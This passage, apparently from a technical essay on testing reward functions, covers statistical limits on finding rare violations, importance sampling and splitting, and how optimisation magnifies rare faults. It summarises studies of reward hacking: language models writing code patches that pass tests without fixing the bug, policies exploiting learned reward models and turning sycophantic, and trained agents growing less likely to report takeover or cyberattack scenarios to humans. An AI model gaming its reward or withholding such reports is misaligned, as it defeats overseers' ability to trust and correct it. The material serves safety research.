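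Random restarts give a bound only through their starting points. Suppose the reward was fixed in advance, the starting layouts were drawn independently from the sampling distribution, and all 300 restarts fail to find a violation. The 300 starting layouts are then an ordinary random sample without a violation, so the rule of three again gives a limit of 1 per cent. The many thousands of layouts the search checked afterwards do not lower this limit.

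Favrin and colleagues acknowledge that when a search finds no failing scenario, no existing falsification method can guarantee that none exists. Le and colleagues do claim a probabilistic guarantee, that their method misses a violation with probability at most δ. This guarantee rests on strong assumptions: that every unsafe run either appears in their graph or starts in a state flagged as risky, that the learned risk estimate is accurate for every state and action, and that the uncertainty estimate detects unfamiliar situations with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof also assumes that the search will explore every such situation, which a budget of 100 runs cannot ensure.

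A designer can measure how well a search works by testing it on rewards with known faults. If the search finds the long detours when p = 6, its failure to find any at p = 20 is more informative, though layouts with detours above 20 may be much harder to reach. To estimate a small violation rate while steering the search towards failures, the designer needs a method that tracks probabilities, such as importance splitting.

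## What have checks of reward functions in use found?

Researchers have checked handwritten reward formulas, test suites that grade computer code, and reward models trained on human judgements. Their methods partly apply to synthesised rewards, because each tests whether bad behaviour can earn as much reward as good behaviour, which a task constraint forbids.

### Driving rewards that rank a crash above parking

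In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details, and could estimate the relevant returns for nine.

The simplest test compares two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

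The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, then leaves its lane and crashes halfway, earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

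A constraint that parking must earn more than the crash would require a collision penalty above 501, but that threshold applies only to routes of that length. If a linear program were given only such routes and returned a penalty of 600, the crash would again earn more than parking on any route longer than about 1.2 km.

The other two rewards ranked the crash below parking and parking below a successful trip. For these, Knox and colleagues computed the indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

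G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a trajectory. One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection with a blocked view. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit:

- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
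- A crash halfway takes 10 steps and earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying parked takes 100 steps and earns −1.

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. At that value, the car makes about 5.1 successful crossings for every crash, from p/(1 − p). Adding the half crossing that ended in the crash and multiplying by a 20-metre path gives one collision every 0.11 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher than one that never sets off.

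The other reward, from a system for driving through crowds, tolerated one collision every 1.02 km. (This figure follows from the full formula, which gives a crash return of about −2,342. The paper prints −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, this collision rate is still 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. All nine rewards therefore failed one test or the other, although one of the seven that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

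Knox and colleagues judged the violations themselves, presuming that any reasonable stakeholder would leave the car parked. They filled gaps in the published details with assumptions that mostly favoured successful driving. They picked the ten papers arbitrarily and reported no confidence interval. Had the nine papers been a random sample, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval for the share with reward functions that favour the crash would be 40 to 97 per cent.

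Both tests suit synthesised rewards because they are linear in the weights. The value of a gamble between two trajectories is the probability-weighted average of their values. A designer can therefore add to the linear program a constraint that driving with more than a given number of crashes must be worse than parking.

Such a constraint can make the weights differ enormously in size. If the designer of the intersection reward wants at least 2,000 km between collisions and leaves the other weights alone, the collision penalty has to rise from 10 to 180,000. If the program limits every weight to between −1 and 1, the reward for reaching the other side shrinks to about 0.000006, and a successful crossing scores only 0.00001 more than staying parked. Small errors in the estimated returns could easily reverse that ranking.

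### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had adjusted the weights or features until the trained agent behaved well enough. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and environment that the designer used.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The paper's subtitle names overfitting and invalid task specifications as two results of the practice. One of their test environments was Hungry-Thirsty, a 16-cell grid where an agent must find food and water and can eat only when not thirsty. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that even practitioners struggled to design a good reward for this environment.

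Synthesis removes the hand-tuning of weights, but a designer can still overfit by repeatedly changing the features or constraints after watching trained agents.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure that needs no trained agent, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the designer ranks the same ones by expected return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

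(P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In the paper's example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking, whereas a person would probably rank it below. These four options form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so their rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

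Without ties, the coefficient equals 1 − 2v, where v is the share of pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. If the pairs came from the sampling distribution, v would be an estimate of the violation rate. The coefficient counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, however serious the mistake.

Muslimani and colleagues tried the measure on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, who had to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They chose the reward that produced better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the formulas, 93 per cent with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain with so few participants. The researchers computed the "expert" ranking of trajectories from the time the agent spent without hunger, rather than asking a human expert,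 so the study does not show how well the measure works when a person's preferences are inconsistent.

The ranking covered 12 trajectories. In this environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a perfect score on 12 is weak evidence that there are no rare violations. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, but at most six pairs can be chosen without reusing a trajectory. Even if the designer drew the trajectories at random and fixed six such pairs in advance, six correct rankings would give an upper bound of only 39 per cent on the violation rate, at 95 per cent confidence.

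### Test suites that accept wrong code

Developers often train language models to write code by rewarding any program that passes a set of tests. The task is usually to fix a bug in an existing project by submitting a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The reward should satisfy the constraint that a correct patch earns more than a wrong one. If a wrong patch passes the tests, the constraint is violated because both patches earn the same reward.

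In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often tests accept incorrect patches. Each task came with a bug report and a reference fix. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and called the task hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix.

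The results depended heavily on the attacking model. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and for 35 tasks across all three. The tests were the same each time, so each figure is only a lower limit on the number of tasks whose tests accept a patch unlike the reference.

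Running the reference fix alongside the patches lowered the rate for Sonnet 4 from 28.6 per cent, in the study's first version of June 2026, to 22.4 per cent, because three of the first version's 14 "hackable" tasks passed only with the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of the reference fix, it reproduced that fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be correct. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

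For Sonnet 5.5, Rajan reports a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points between runs. This reflects chance variation in the attacks but not in the choice of tasks. For Sonnet 4's 11 tasks out of 49, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 12 to 37 per cent, but this assumes a random sample. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one, so all 49 came from two of the dataset's 12 projects.

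The study also covered newer benchmarks, patches that models had submitted to a public leaderboard, and patches that developers had already used as training data:

| What was checked | Hackable or wrong |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tasks, Sonnet 4 attacking | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | 28 or 29 of 49 (57.8% on average) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 23 of 100 |
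| DeepSWE 1.1 tasks | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 passing leaderboard patches | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
| SWE-smith training patches | 60 of 873 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training patches | 26 of 485 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training patches | 9 of 384 (2.3%) |

The two DeepSWE rows differ much as a violation rate differs from a failure rate. An attacker could exploit 8 per cent of the tasks, but fewer than 1 per cent of the passing patches from the five leading models were confirmed as wrong. Common faults in the patches included answers that worked only for the tested values, code that recognised the test, incomplete fixes and missing security checks.

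Running the code showed that these training and leaderboard patches behaved differently from the reference. Language models then decided whether the difference made a patch wrong, and no person labelled the cases. For the SWE-smith patches, Rajan gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.4 to 8.7 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because the model reviews sometimes disagreed. Both reviews rejected 6.4 per cent of the patches, and at least one rejected 10.5 per cent.

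Repairing the tests was harder than finding the faults. A language model wrote new tests, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct code. In one run, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Like a test that rejects correct code, a false counterexample added to a linear program can rule out a correct solution.

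In a larger study, *Hardening agent benchmarks with adversarial hacker-fixer loops* (2026), one language model attacks tasks and another repairs them. By Rajan's account, it found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16.4 per cent) hackable. A language model confirmed the attacks, and people checked 49 of the environments by hand. The large sample does not remove that model's errors. In Rajan's own experiments, when a judge declared an attack blocked, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the code, although it was judging repairs rather than attacks.

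Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. An attacker looking for wrong patches that pass would never find this fault, so a designer also has to check that acceptable behaviour passes.

Different searches also find different faults. An agent attacking a set of scientific tasks failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference answers for 40 tasks in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers, and the agent had attacked the tasks of four of these graders without success. A designer could similarly test a synthesised reward by making acceptable trajectories worse in known ways and checking that their returns fall.

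The rates do not apply to synthesised rewards, because a test suite usually gives a pass or a fail, whereas a synthesised reward adds up weighted features. The more useful parallel is the comparison with a trusted reference, which for a synthesised reward can be an acceptable policy. Comparing returns then needs no judge, as long as the task states clearly which policies are unacceptable.

### Learned reward models

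Some rewards come from a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" model to earn high scores from such a network by exploiting its mistakes. At the same time, they trained an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the network's internal activity. They then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a new model.

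Before reinforcement learning, 3.8 per cent of coding answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests. Ordinary training on the reward raised this to 56.9 per cent, while training with the Auditor raised it to 18.4 per cent. Sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 34.1 per cent to 67.6 per cent with ordinary training and to 36.4 per cent with the Auditor. GPT-4 classified the coding answers. The published rates have no confidence intervals.

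The score alone could not distinguish the exploits from good answers. Among 500 good answers and 500 exploits chosen for their high scores, the good answers scored 0.91 on average and the exploits 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The Auditor misclassified 4 to 9 per cent of answers, depending on the task and the type of error.

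That accuracy was enough to improve training, but it would be too low to measure a rare fault. If one answer in 1,000 were an exploit and the Auditor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good answers, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every exploit it caught.

A weighted sum of features has no internal layers for an Auditor to inspect, but a designer can see directly which features gave an unacceptable trajectory its high return. Beigi and colleagues caution that their method may miss faults that come from the preference data. The equivalent for a synthesised reward would be a mistake in the task statement. Checking the reward against that statement would not reveal the mistake.

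### Faults found before training and during it

The rise from 3.8 to 56.9 per cent shows why checks before training can miss faults that later become common. The reward model stayed the same, but training changed which answers the model being trained produced. A designer who samples trajectories from an untrained agent has the same problem, because training will change which trajectories the agent produces.

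In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) describes checks at both stages for a large language model. Before training, a coding agent attempted each coding task four times. An auditing agent then worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt, and compared its verdict with the reward. For tasks with a reference fix, the team also ran the tests eight times to exclude those with unstable results.

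These numbers are small for any single task. If a test gives the wrong result at random, eight correct results in a row show only that its error rate is at most 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If an agent takes a shortcut in one attempt out of 1,000, four attempts have a 0.4 per cent chance of showing it. But each training step used about 25,000 attempts (16 at each of 1,568 prompts). If every task had a shortcut that rare, about 25 attempts in each step would use one.

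The team therefore added a directed search, in which a "hack agent" looked for weaknesses in the prepared environments. It started from exploits seen in early experiments, often cases where an agent had found a published solution instead of working one out. The hack agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training. The team kept fixing exploits and searching again, finding more, until the agent found none in any environment. An unsuccessful search does not put an upper limit on how many remain.

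The team kept auditing the model's attempts during training, because a changing policy may start using shortcuts that the earlier search missed. A grading agent set the reward to zero for confirmed exploits. If a synthesised reward were overridden in this way, a policy's value would no longer be a weighted sum of its feature expectations, so the linear program's guarantees would not cover the reward the agent receives.

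In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine cooperating agents in 147 environments. They sort the reward hacks into five classes: leaked reference answers, solutions recoverable from the environment, delegation in tasks that were meant to be done from scratch, lookup tables, and constant answers that earn a score. Leaked solutions also appear in *MiMo-V2.6*, and Rajan's examples include lookup tables, so the five classes are a reasonable starting list when searching for reward hacks before training.

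Zarov and colleagues found another change only by testing the model at successive stages of training. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions throughout. But in two of three scenarios, which involved a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to a human, and the decline persisted. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

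Knox and colleagues list missing features among the warning signs in a reward, since outcomes that a reward does not measure cannot affect it. If a designer wrote no constraint about reporting, no sample of the task's constraints, however large, would reveal a violation. Someone could find the omission only by observing how trained agents behave or by comparing the list of features with the task's purpose.

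## How do rare violations escape detection?

A designer who draws layouts at random from the right distribution can still miss a fault, simply because none of the draws contains it. At a violation rate of v, n independent layouts are all free of violations with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, so the test finds at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

The delivery robot's reward fails in 1 layout out of 1,000, so a test of 300 layouts finds nothing 74 per cent of the time. For a chance c of finding at least one violation, the designer needs

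n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − v)

With c = 0.95 this gives 2,995 layouts. By the rule of three, the number is about 3/v for small v, so a fault that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many layouts.

Estimating the violation rate, v, takes far more layouts than finding one violation. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a paper on rare breakdowns in wireless networks, gives the relative variance (the variance divided by v²) of an estimate from n plain draws as (1 − v)/(vn). A relative error of 10 per cent, meaning a standard deviation of a tenth of v, requires a relative variance of 0.01, so n = 100(1 − v)/v.

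| Violation rate | Layouts for a 95% chance of one violation | Time at one second per layout | Layouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours | 999,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 35 days | about 100 million |

Repairing a reward moves it down this table because the remaining violations are rarer. Suppose the counterexample with a detour of 8 has led the program to raise the penalty for a wet cell from 6 to 8, and 1 layout in 10,000 has a longer detour. The next test needs ten times as many layouts as the last. The remaining fault still matters, because a fleet of robots that meets 100 new layouts a day has a 97 per cent chance of meeting at least one bad layout within a year.

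### The limits of testing

Engineers ran into this problem with the software that flies aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

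Butler and Finelli also asked whether the record of past repairs could shorten the test. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates that engineers measure as they remove bugs, and extrapolates it to the final version. In data from one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve reached the required level only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. A designer who extrapolates the violation rate from one repaired reward to the next would have the same difficulty, because the curve may predict how many faults must be removed, but the designer would still have to find them.

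Most of these durations assume the test runs at the speed of real operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing the same requirement would take 1.3 years if the system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. Checks of a reward can also run much faster than real operation, since a computer can compare two routes on a small grid sooner than a robot can drive them. At a millisecond per layout, checking three million layouts takes 50 minutes.

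In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit a paper they wrote in 1990, which made a similar argument. They accept that cheap computing has eased the limit on the length of tests, but this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulated environment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. They add that the 1990 paper set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability testing can support, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its builders can afford, although people often cite the paper as setting the limit at 1 in 10,000 or 100,000. Meanwhile, the requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B needed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a later reactor design needed 10⁻⁹.

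A long run of tests without a violation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a designer initially considers every violation rate equally likely, then tests n layouts and finds no violations. The probability that the next n layouts are also free of violations is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half when n is large. To be confident about a million future layouts, the designer would have to test many millions or have other reasons to trust the reward.

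### Importance sampling

When checking more layouts would take too long, the designer can make bad layouts more common in the sample and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling:

1. Choose a proposal distribution, under which violations should be more frequent than under the sampling distribution.
2. Draw n layouts from the proposal and check each one.
3. Give each violation a weight, which is the layout's probability under the sampling distribution divided by its probability under the proposal.
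4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose 1 per cent of layouts contain a long wet strip, 1 in 100 of these has a detour above 8, and no other layout does. The violation rate is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the designer draws a strip layout half the time, 1 draw in 200 is a violation, and each violation has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A sample of 20,000 should contain about 100 violations, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.02/20,000 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need a million layouts to achieve the same relative error.

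A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain sampling. Suppose the designer has overlooked that layouts with scattered puddles, the other 99 per cent of layouts, contribute as many violations as strips do, so that the true rate is 2 in 10,000. To see as many violations as possible, the designer draws strips 99 per cent of the time. A sample of 20,000 then has a 98 per cent chance of containing no violation with scattered puddles. In that case the estimate is near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and looks precise because it rests on about 200 violations with equal weights. In the other 2 per cent of samples, a single violation with scattered puddles has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 25 times the true rate.

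The designer can limit this damage by taking some draws from the original distribution. If a tenth come from it, no weight can exceed 10. But if all the other draws are strips, a sample of 20,000 still misses the scattered puddles 82 per cent of the time. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a method that similarly puts coverage first, then refines the proposal with an explicit control on the variance. If the proposal gives some bad layouts zero probability, they never appear in its samples, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

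### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the distribution alone and approaches the rare event in stages. According to *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026), its disadvantage is that the user typically has to know in advance some quantity that tracks progress towards the event. López uses this version:

1. Choose a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and a series of levels for it. The last level is the failure itself.
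2. Start M runs and follow each until it reaches the first level or its time is up.
3. Record the fraction of runs that reached the level, and save the state of the simulator at the moment each one did.
4. Pick M of the saved states at random, allowing repeats, and continue each with fresh random numbers towards the next level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last level, and multiply the fractions.

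The product estimates the failure rate because the probability of reaching the last level is the probability of reaching the first, times the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes a related version, RESTART, in which split runs merge again when they fall below a level.

This suits a robot with slipping wheels, which may drift towards the water over the course of a run. A layout doesn't develop over time, so for violation rates the designer needs a variant called subset simulation. The score can be the detour d. After each stage, the designer copies the layouts that passed the level and redraws a few cells of each copy from the sampling distribution. The designer keeps a change only if the layout still passes the level and offers both kinds of route. After many changes, the copies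 are new layouts that follow the sampling distribution restricted to that level.

Suppose 1 layout in 10 has a detour above 2, and a tenth of those have a detour above 4, a tenth of those above 6, and a tenth of those above 8. The violation rate at a penalty of 8 is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. López approximates the relative variance of the product as the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) over the stages, where pₖ is the probability of passing stage k and M is the number of layouts sampled per stage. Each stage contributes 0.9/(0.1 × M) = 9/M, so the total is 36/M. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 36/M = 0.01, so M = 3,600. The four stages together need 14,400 layouts, compared with a million for plain sampling.

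The formula ignores the dependence between stages. Copies of the same layout resemble each other until the designer has changed many cells, so a real calculation needs more than 3,600 per stage. The designer can measure the actual error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

The saving also depends on where the levels are. *Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that the variance is smallest when all the stages have essentially the same probability. With stages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, the violation rate is again 1 in 10,000, but the last stage alone contributes 999/M, so the designer needs about 100,000 layouts per stage.

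Importance splitting fails when no score rises before the fault appears. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) requires at minimum that a score reach its final threshold exactly when the event has occurred. An ideal score also ranks unfinished runs by their probability of ending in the event. A score of 1 for bad layouts and 0 for all others meets the minimum, but it leaves a single stage that each layout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. With 3,600 layouts, there is a 70 per cent chance that none passes and the estimate is zero.

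*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that fail when several timers expire in an unusual combination. A score that ignores the timers doesn't distinguish a run about to fail from a safe one. The paper's method works backwards from the failure to find which timer values can still lead to it, and includes these in the score. A reward that fails only when two automatic doors close in a particular order would need a similar score, since the positions of the puddles don't indicate that a failure is near.

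### A rule missing from the sample

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, preprint, August 2026) shows what can happen when a synthesised program passes a random test that never exercised its fault. The programs are world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, so applying the work to rewards takes some care. Aguilar Martín gave language models an incomplete description of an environment and 40 random runs, and asked for code that reproduces the environment's behaviour. The procedure accepted a program if it matched every step of the same 40 runs, and a planner then used the program to choose actions.

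In the main experiment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. The description left out the wall. If a random run hits the wall with probability r, then N runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, the same formula as for layouts. With the wall at position 8, r was about 1 per cent, and the formula predicts that a model without the wall passes 66.2 per cent of tests of 40 runs each. In 300 such tests, it passed 66.7 per cent. With the wall at position 4, r was 13.5 per cent, and the predicted and measured pass rates were both 0.3 per cent.

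Aguilar Martín defines the danger of a faulty program as the miss probability multiplied by the "play cost", the return that the planner loses by relying on the program. A play cost of 1 means that the planner does as badly as random actions. With the wall at position 8, two versions of GPT-5.4 each wrote programs from the same 20 samples. Ten samples contained no contact with the wall, and from these both models wrote programs without a wall, which passed the test. The planner then drove the cart into the wall and kept it there, at a play cost of 0.999. From the other ten, both models worked out the missing rule. When the missing rule was a two-dimensional region instead, no program recovered it in 156 attempts, even though the samples included contacts with the region.

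The miss probability also applies to rewards, because it requires only independent draws. The effect on play doesn't carry over directly, because it depends on whether the agent seeks out the fault. Aguilar Martín also designed the environments so that random runs would rarely reach the missing rule. The experiments therefore show how a test can fail, but not how often tests fail in practice.

The test missed the absent wall equally often whether it allowed errors of 0.3 or of 10⁻⁹, because a program without the wall is exactly right everywhere else. Doubling the drag on the cart, by contrast, caused a visible error in every run. Rewards should behave similarly. A reward with no penalty for water would fail in every layout where the dry route is longer, so a small test would reveal the fault. A reward with no penalty for lava fails only in layouts that contain lava, and comparing returns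 more precisely in other layouts would not reveal the fault.

A separate acceptance test makes a miss less likely, since the fault must then be absent from both samples. With N runs for synthesis and n fresh ones for the test, the probability of a miss is (1 − r)ᴺ⁺ⁿ. If the robot's designer used 1,000 layouts for synthesis and 300 for the test, there would be a 27 per cent chance that none of the 1,300 had a detour above 6.

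Changing how play-throughs are sampled can help more than drawing a larger sample. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, an earlier paper on board and card games, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a game in which a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random play-throughs. Replacing one random play-through with one by a trusted planner produced four errors in 8,190 checks, enough to reject the model. The planner was a good proposal distribution, although a single guided play-through can't give an estimate of the violation rate.

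### When the test cannot show the fault

The formulas so far assume that a violation becomes visible once the designer has drawn it, but a simulation that stops too early can hide it. Suppose a layout's shortest route through one wet cell takes 30 steps and its shortest dry route takes 38. Under the original penalty of 6, the wet route earns 10 − 30 − 6 = −26 and the dry route earns 10 − 38 = −28, so the wet route wrongly scores higher. If the simulation stops after 25 steps, neither route has reached the goal. The dry route has earned −25, and the wet route has earned −25 − 6 = −31 if it has already crossed the wet cell. The constraint then appears to hold because the shortened simulation includes the penalty for the water but leaves out the extra steps of the detour.

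Short runs also miss failures that need time to develop. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, about 1 per cent of 100-step runs fail, but about 9.5 per cent of 1,000-step runs do. A designer who reports a failure rate should therefore also state the run length.

A gap in the simulator is harder to notice, because the simulator never produces the situations in which the reward fails. Suppose the simulator leaves out 1 per cent of the layouts in the robot's building, perhaps those with a trolley blocking a corridor. Three million simulated layouts without a violation would limit the violation rate to one in a million for the other 99 per cent, but the rate in the building could still be slightly above 1 per cent. Importance sampling and splitting do not help, since both draw from the same simulator.

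A simulator written by a language model could also leave out the wall, and random runs would then test the reward in a world without it. Comparing the simulator with records from the real building gives some protection. If the simulator could have produced all of 300 layouts drawn at random from the records, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is missing at most 1 per cent of the building's layouts.

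The detector, the program that decides whether a run has failed, can also miss failures. If it catches only a share s of them, the designer has to divide the upper limit on the failure rate by s. For example, a detector that reads the robot's position at every second step misses about half of the visits to a single wet cell, so after 3,000 runs without a detected failure, the limit is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. The designer can estimate s by testing the detector on runs with known failures. If it catches all of 100 such runs, s is at least 97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kinds of failure the designer thought to include. Checking runs more carefully may raise s, but it takes longer. Butler and Finelli note that a test often takes far longer than running the system because someone has to determine whether each output is correct.

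Finally, a report can omit faults that the tests found. Readers can use the union bound to correct for testing several candidates, but only if they know how many were tested. If a designer tests 20 rewards on 300 layouts each, and all 20 have a violation rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one shows no violations is 63 per cent. Readers who see only that one will take its clean test as good evidence that its violation rate is below 1 per cent.

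## Does a low violation rate limit the harm once an agent optimises the reward?

The delivery robot cannot choose its building, so it meets layouts with a long detour equally often however well it plans. For faults that depend only on the layout, the violation rate therefore carries over to the agent's behaviour. Within a layout, however, the robot chooses where to go. If a rare behaviour earns too much reward, an agent that maximises reward will make that behaviour common.

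### A faulty corner

Suppose a faulty sensor in the corner opposite the start reports that the robot has reached its goal. The robot stops there, and the reward function counts a new delivery at every step until the episode ends at step 100. The corner is nine diagonal moves from the start, so a robot that drives straight to it is credited with 92 deliveries and earns 920 − 100 = 820 points. A real delivery in 8 steps earns 10 − 8 = 2 points.

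The designer tests the reward on rollouts from a route planner that makes occasional random moves. The constraint is that any rollout with unacceptable behaviour must earn less than an honest delivery. One rollout in a million violates this constraint by straying into the corner and earning more. A test of 10,000 rollouts misses the fault 99 per cent of the time, and the designer then uses the rule of three to report a violation rate of at most 0.03 per cent. That limit is correct for the planner's rollouts, but a robot that maximises the reward goes to the corner and fails in every episode.

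### How far optimisation can raise the rate

Let P(x) be the probability of rollout x under the sampling distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the optimised policy. Suppose Q(x) is never more than C times P(x). Adding up over all the rollouts that violate a constraint gives

failure rate = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ C × P(x) = C × ε

where ε is the violation rate. The same inequality limited the damage when the robot moved to a different building, but there the change of distribution had nothing to do with the reward. Here the agent causes the change, and it moves towards whatever earns most. In the corner example, the optimised policy makes a one-in-a-million event certain, so C is at least a million. The bound on the failure rate is then 1, which is no bound at all.

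The argument also applies to average harm when harms vary in size. If the sampled rollouts cause an average harm of h, the optimised policy causes an average harm of at most C × h.

The designer can compute the ratio for a given rollout from the two policies alone. Both policies face the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel, leaving

Q(x)/P(x) = product over all steps of (optimised policy's probability of the action taken) / (sampling policy's probability of it)

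Small changes in action probabilities compound over a trajectory. If optimisation makes each chosen action 10 per cent more likely, a 100-step trajectory can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. A violation rate of one in a million before optimisation then guarantees only a failure rate below 1.4 per cent afterwards.

One proposal is to fix C in advance. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions instead of taking the single best. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which caps C at 1/q. If the robot picked at random from the top tenth of the planner's rollouts,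 C would be 10, and the robot would visit the corner in 10 episodes out of a million.

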